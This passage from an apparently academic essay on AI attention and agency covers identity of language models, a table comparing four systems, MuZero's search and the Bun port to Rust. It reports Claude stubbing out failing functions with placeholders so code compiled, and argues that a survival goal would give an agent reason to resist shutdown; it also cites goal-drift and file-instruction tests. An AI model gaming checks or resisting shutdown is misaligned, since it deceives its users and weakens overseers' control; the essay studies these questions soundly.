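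An agent that is deleted when it runs out of credits would probably not satisfy the enactivists. Many machines already track how far they are from a set point and correct themselves, and *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* contrasts having one's own standards with having standards that come from outside. Credits matter to the agent's survival only because an engineer wrote the deletion rule. The engineer could reverse it, so that the agent was deleted for having too many credits, without changing anything else about the agent. Nobody could do this to a bacterium that swims towards sugar, because it uses the sugar to maintain the processes that move it towards more. The credit account would make the agent more of a source of its own behaviour and give it something like a norm, but the agent still would not produce itself.

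A machine that bought its own computing time, replaced its failing parts and retrained itself on its own experience would come closer. Barandiaran and Almendros could hardly exclude it for lacking a metabolism, since they allow that habits can sustain an identity too, but others would. Montemayor discusses Margaret Boden's argument that computers can model metabolism but cannot have one, so if minds require life and life requires metabolism, no computer has a mind. He agrees that phenomenal consciousness requires life, but not that intelligence does.

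The credit account would not be enough for Montemayor either. He points out that plants keep themselves alive without attending to anything, so self-maintenance does not amount to attention. An attentive machine would also need to represent its surroundings accurately for purposes of its own. The database agent already has to represent the log accurately to recover the records, and with a credit account it would also have to do so to survive. Montemayor would then have to decide whether survival was the agent's own purpose or another one that engineers had supplied, a question his distinction left open.

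The account would also make little difference to the two claims about Opus. If one copy had more than enough credits to be safe and another had no credits at all, both would read the file, act on the remark about the log and ignore the one about the kernel, and both would stop if the records turned up elsewhere. If the request guided one copy's selection, it guided the other's in the same way. The copy with credits has an additional goal, to keep running, which could affect what we owe it or how far we can trust it. Engineers who added this goal just to satisfy a definition would be taking a real risk, because an agent that loses everything when it is switched off has a reason to prevent that.

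## The tests applied to four systems

The copies of the database agent with and without credits run on the same parameters, but only the copy with credits has the goal of staying in credit. Whether "Opus" has that goal therefore depends on what the name refers to. Judgements about AI systems most often go wrong when people test one thing and draw a conclusion about another.

### What is being judged

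A language model's name can refer to its stored parameters, one run of the model on a single conversation, the character it presents, or the model together with its memory and tools. *The Artificial Self* argues that several ways of drawing the boundary are coherent. If so, the choice should depend on what one wants to attribute.

The stored parameters are rarely the right thing to credit with attention or agency. They do nothing until a computer runs them, they don't change during a conversation, and they can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another. The hardware is no better a choice, because one server can process many conversations at once, and successive parts of one conversation may run on servers in different states (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that we talk to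 a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

A company can switch a conversation to a different model partway through. Chalmers thinks the same entity continues, but Beckmann and Butlin think a new one takes over. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan, because only the model that computed the keys and values carrying the plan can use them. The new model might end the line with "habit" instead. This is a good reason to treat one run of one model as the system when making claims about what guides its behaviour.

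A model produces each token in a separate step, and Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the unchanged parameters connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions). The model can use the transcript to rebuild everything those connections carry, which weakens this reply. But a functional attribution needs only a state that forms earlier and guides what the model writes later, such as the plan to write "rabbit".

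*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character has a mind, however many models produce it, because we need to attribute mental states to it to predict the conversation efficiently. This approach suits questions about values and personality, which can change during a run. It works less well for attention and goal pursuit because, like the intentional stance, it doesn't identify the process that produces the behaviour.

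To judge a language agent, we also have to include its tools and memory, because its commands have no effect without them. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 such systems and gave each named product one entry, even if it could run on several models. That is enough detail for a catalogue, but a test result should specify the model, the scaffolding and what was in memory, because different models behaved very differently inside the same scaffolding in the database tasks.

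### Agents without a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language agents lack the stable identity of ordinary agents. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognisable as the same agent within and across sessions, and reasonably consistent. Language agents have trouble with all of this because the underlying model keeps no record between calls, samples its outputs at random, reacts strongly to small changes in wording and interacts with the world only through text. They think memory doesn't solve the problem, because stored notes are just more text in the prompt. If two agents share a model and some of their notes, it may be unclear whether there are two agents.

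Their conclusion that language agents struggle to meet any standard of agency goes too far. Their argument affects attributions that have to hold from one run to the next, such as lasting goals, commitments, settled beliefs and desires, needs of one's own and responsibility for past actions. A promise, for example, means little if the agent that made it won't exist when it has to be kept. But within a single run, Opus can select the remark about the log and abandon the repair when the records turn up, and neither requires a later run to be the same agent.

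Random variation is not a serious obstacle either, since a hungry rat doesn't press the lever at every opportunity. Schulz and Scheuber compare sets of repeated runs rather than single replies. Their test for what a state belongs to is to start a new conversation without any memory file. If the state disappears, it was in the text, and if it remains, it is in the parameters. Opus's goal of recovering the records would disappear, but its tendency to put the user's request above instructions in files would probably remain. If that tendency also survived changes in wording, we could attribute it to the model across runs.

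### The four systems compared

The image classifier in the table is AlexNet, which labels one picture. The game player is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and whose weights are now fixed. The chatbot answers one prompt without tools, and the language agent works on software for days.

A system counts as sensitive to outcomes only if it passes tests like outcome devaluation without retraining. "Disputed" covers mixed evidence as well as disagreement about the standard.

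| System | Selection that guides a response | Task-governed control under conflict | Sensitivity to outcomes | Use of a model of outcomes | Needs of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Disputed: the picture guides the label, but perhaps as a reflex | Not met: it cannot receive a task | Not met: it gets no information about what a label leads to | Not met: it represents pictures, not results | Not met: no label is good or bad for it |
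| Game player | Met: the position guides a choice between moves | Not met: it has one fixed goal | Disputed: it learned moves for their effects but cannot adapt without retraining | Met: it searches ahead, though reliably only in familiar play | Not met: a high score does nothing for it |
| Chatbot | Met: the question affects which words guide the answer | Met: for short conflicts, less so for long lists | Disputed: training rewarded whole answers, but no result comes back | Untested: it can plan a rhyme, but perhaps not a reader's reaction | Not met: the answer serves the user |
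| Language agent | Met: a remark in a file can guide its commands | Disputed: results differ greatly between models | Untested: only a small model in a grid has partly passed | Disputed: a small model had a map, but may not have used it | Not met: the goal is the user's and ends with the task |

MuZero's row depends on how it searches. For each move it considers, a learned network predicts the reward and a new internal state, from which MuZero can consider further moves. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), these internal states don't have to match real positions, as long as they lead to the right predictions of reward. At each point in the search, MuZero explores the move with the highest score:

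score = Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and p is how much weight the network gave the move before the search. N is how many times the search has tried any move from that point, n is how many times it has tried this one, and c is about 1.25.

Suppose the search has tried a favourite move (p = 0.8) 15 times, with an average value of 0.5, and an unusual move (p = 0.1) once, with a value of 0.6. The favourite scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the unusual move scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, so MuZero explores the unusual move next. If the network had given the unusual move a p of 0.01, it would have scored 0.625, and the search would have returned to the favourite despite its lower value. The network's learned probabilities therefore influence which moves MuZero explores, but the search can override them, so MuZero's moves are not mere reflexes.

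*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that in three games, MuZero did much better when it searched than when it followed the network's first preferences, though it cites an earlier study in which searching during play added little in most games. The learned model's predictions also got worse the further a way of playing departed from what MuZero had practised, so MuZero has foresight, but only in familiar play.

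MuZero would also have trouble with devaluation. If the rules changed so that the lowest score won, it would keep pursuing the highest score until engineers retrained it, because its reward predictions are part of its fixed weights. As with DQN, Butlin would still count it as a minimal agent, but Kenton and colleagues generally would not.

The chatbot does better than the agent under conflict, even though the two may have the same parameters, because the tests differ. The distraction in a Stroop task is only a word, but in the database task it is itself an instruction, and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. The agent has the advantage of seeing the results of its commands, so an experimenter can change what a command does and let the agent detect the change from those results. A chatbot's answer ends the episode, so the experimenter has to describe the change in the prompt.

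All four systems get the same result in the last column. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the preferences it measured in a range of recent language models did not work as incentives, though it did not test the latest frontier models. Anyone who agrees with Montemayor that attention must serve the system's own needs will conclude that none of the four attends, whatever the results in the other columns.

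### Eleven days of work on Bun

Long tasks seem to offer stronger evidence of agency than any short test. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best documented. Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days, and the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but some outside evidence supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now runs on the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

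The port shows that the whole arrangement could do long and varied work and correct many of its own mistakes. But no single run of Claude worked for all 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once, with implementers and reviewers in separate contexts. Shared files and Sumner provided continuity between runs. The files included a guide to translating the code and a list of about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner monitored the work and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong, such as when copies working in the same folder kept disrupting one another's changes.

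The persistence came partly from the software, which handed out work in a loop until no errors remained, so it is weak evidence that any copy of Claude was persistent. Everitt and colleagues had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Their two further measures of goal-directedness were whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower of blocks and how many measurements it would take before settling on an estimate of height. They warn that the number of measurements can't separate deliberate effort from habit, because a model that has to give the same output repeatedly can get stuck in a loop.

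Sumner had one copy of Claude write each piece of code and at least two others look for reasons why it was wrong. He says that the writer "wants the code to get accepted" and the reviewer wants to find problems. These aims would be contradictory if they belonged to Claude's parameters, but not if they belong to separate runs, in which case the prompt explains the difference.

One of the failures is more informative about goals than the finished port. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with placeholders. The result would compile but would not be a working copy of Bun, so the behaviour fits the literal request better than its purpose. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The writers may have begun to aim at working code,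 or the reviewers may just have been rejecting everything else.

*AgentHabit* (2026) similarly notes that benchmarks measure how well agents complete tasks but reveal little about how thoroughly they check their work or handle ambiguous instructions. An experimenter would have to run a devaluation test during the port to find out what the copies of Claude were pursuing. The experimenter could tell some copies that Bun was dropping its CSS parser, the part that reads web-page styling, and tell others that it was dropping some unrelated part. The parser's errors would stay on the list. If the copies were repairing errors to get Bun working, only the first group should skip the parser's errors.

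A test of selection could follow the one proposed for the kernel instruction. In the first version, a comment in the old code would contain an instruction to make an irrelevant change, such as renaming a function in another file. In the second, the user would assign that renaming as the task.

Another test is whether the agent's notes guide its actions or merely accompany them. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) allowed models only six responses, such as choosing one of two options, deferring, or recalling an earlier commitment. The experimenters' manipulation determined the correct response in advance, and the scoring ignored the model's explanations. In the Bun project, an experimenter could change one rule in the translation guide and check whether the code changed with it.

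Agents that work for days also need to be tested for goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents manage a portfolio of shares, with goals such as making profits or reducing emissions. After a period with a competing goal, agents that no longer stated the original goal nearly always described a mixture of the two. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright. These models are old, and an agent's stated goal may differ from the one it pursues, so the same test on a current agent should also examine its actions.

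### Common errors

Inferring attention from a component's name is a common error. If engineers rebuilt AlexNet with transformer layers, it would compute attention weights for every picture, but its row of the table would not change. It would still have no way to receive a task. The word "agent" in a product's name is equally poor evidence of agency.

A model can produce persuasive, fluent speech in the first person by extending what people have written. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 took an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose into the range for high anxiety after it read about a car accident or a military ambush, and fell after it read a relaxation text. GPT-4's training text describes how people respond to such things, so it could have given these answers without any state that resembled anxiety.

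Some people have written to Chalmers to say they believe a conscious being emerged during their conversations with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin reproduced this kind of conversation with Qwen 3 32B. They then edited the keys and values stored from the model's own turns, shifting them towards its usual character as a helpful assistant, and left the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The answer depended on which character was active, so it is poor evidence that the system is an agent. There is better evidence that MuZero chooses by looking ahead, although it never talks about itself.

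The opposite error is to deny attention or agency because a system failed one task. Arghal and colleagues let their model see the whole grid because language agents, including frontier models, did badly when part of a grid was hidden and often retraced their steps. Such an agent may have a goal but be unable to keep track of where it has been, just as a person who keeps walking down the same corridor in an unfamiliar building may still be trying to find the exit. As with the conflict tasks, an experimenter has to rule out such explanations before treating the failure as evidence against agency.
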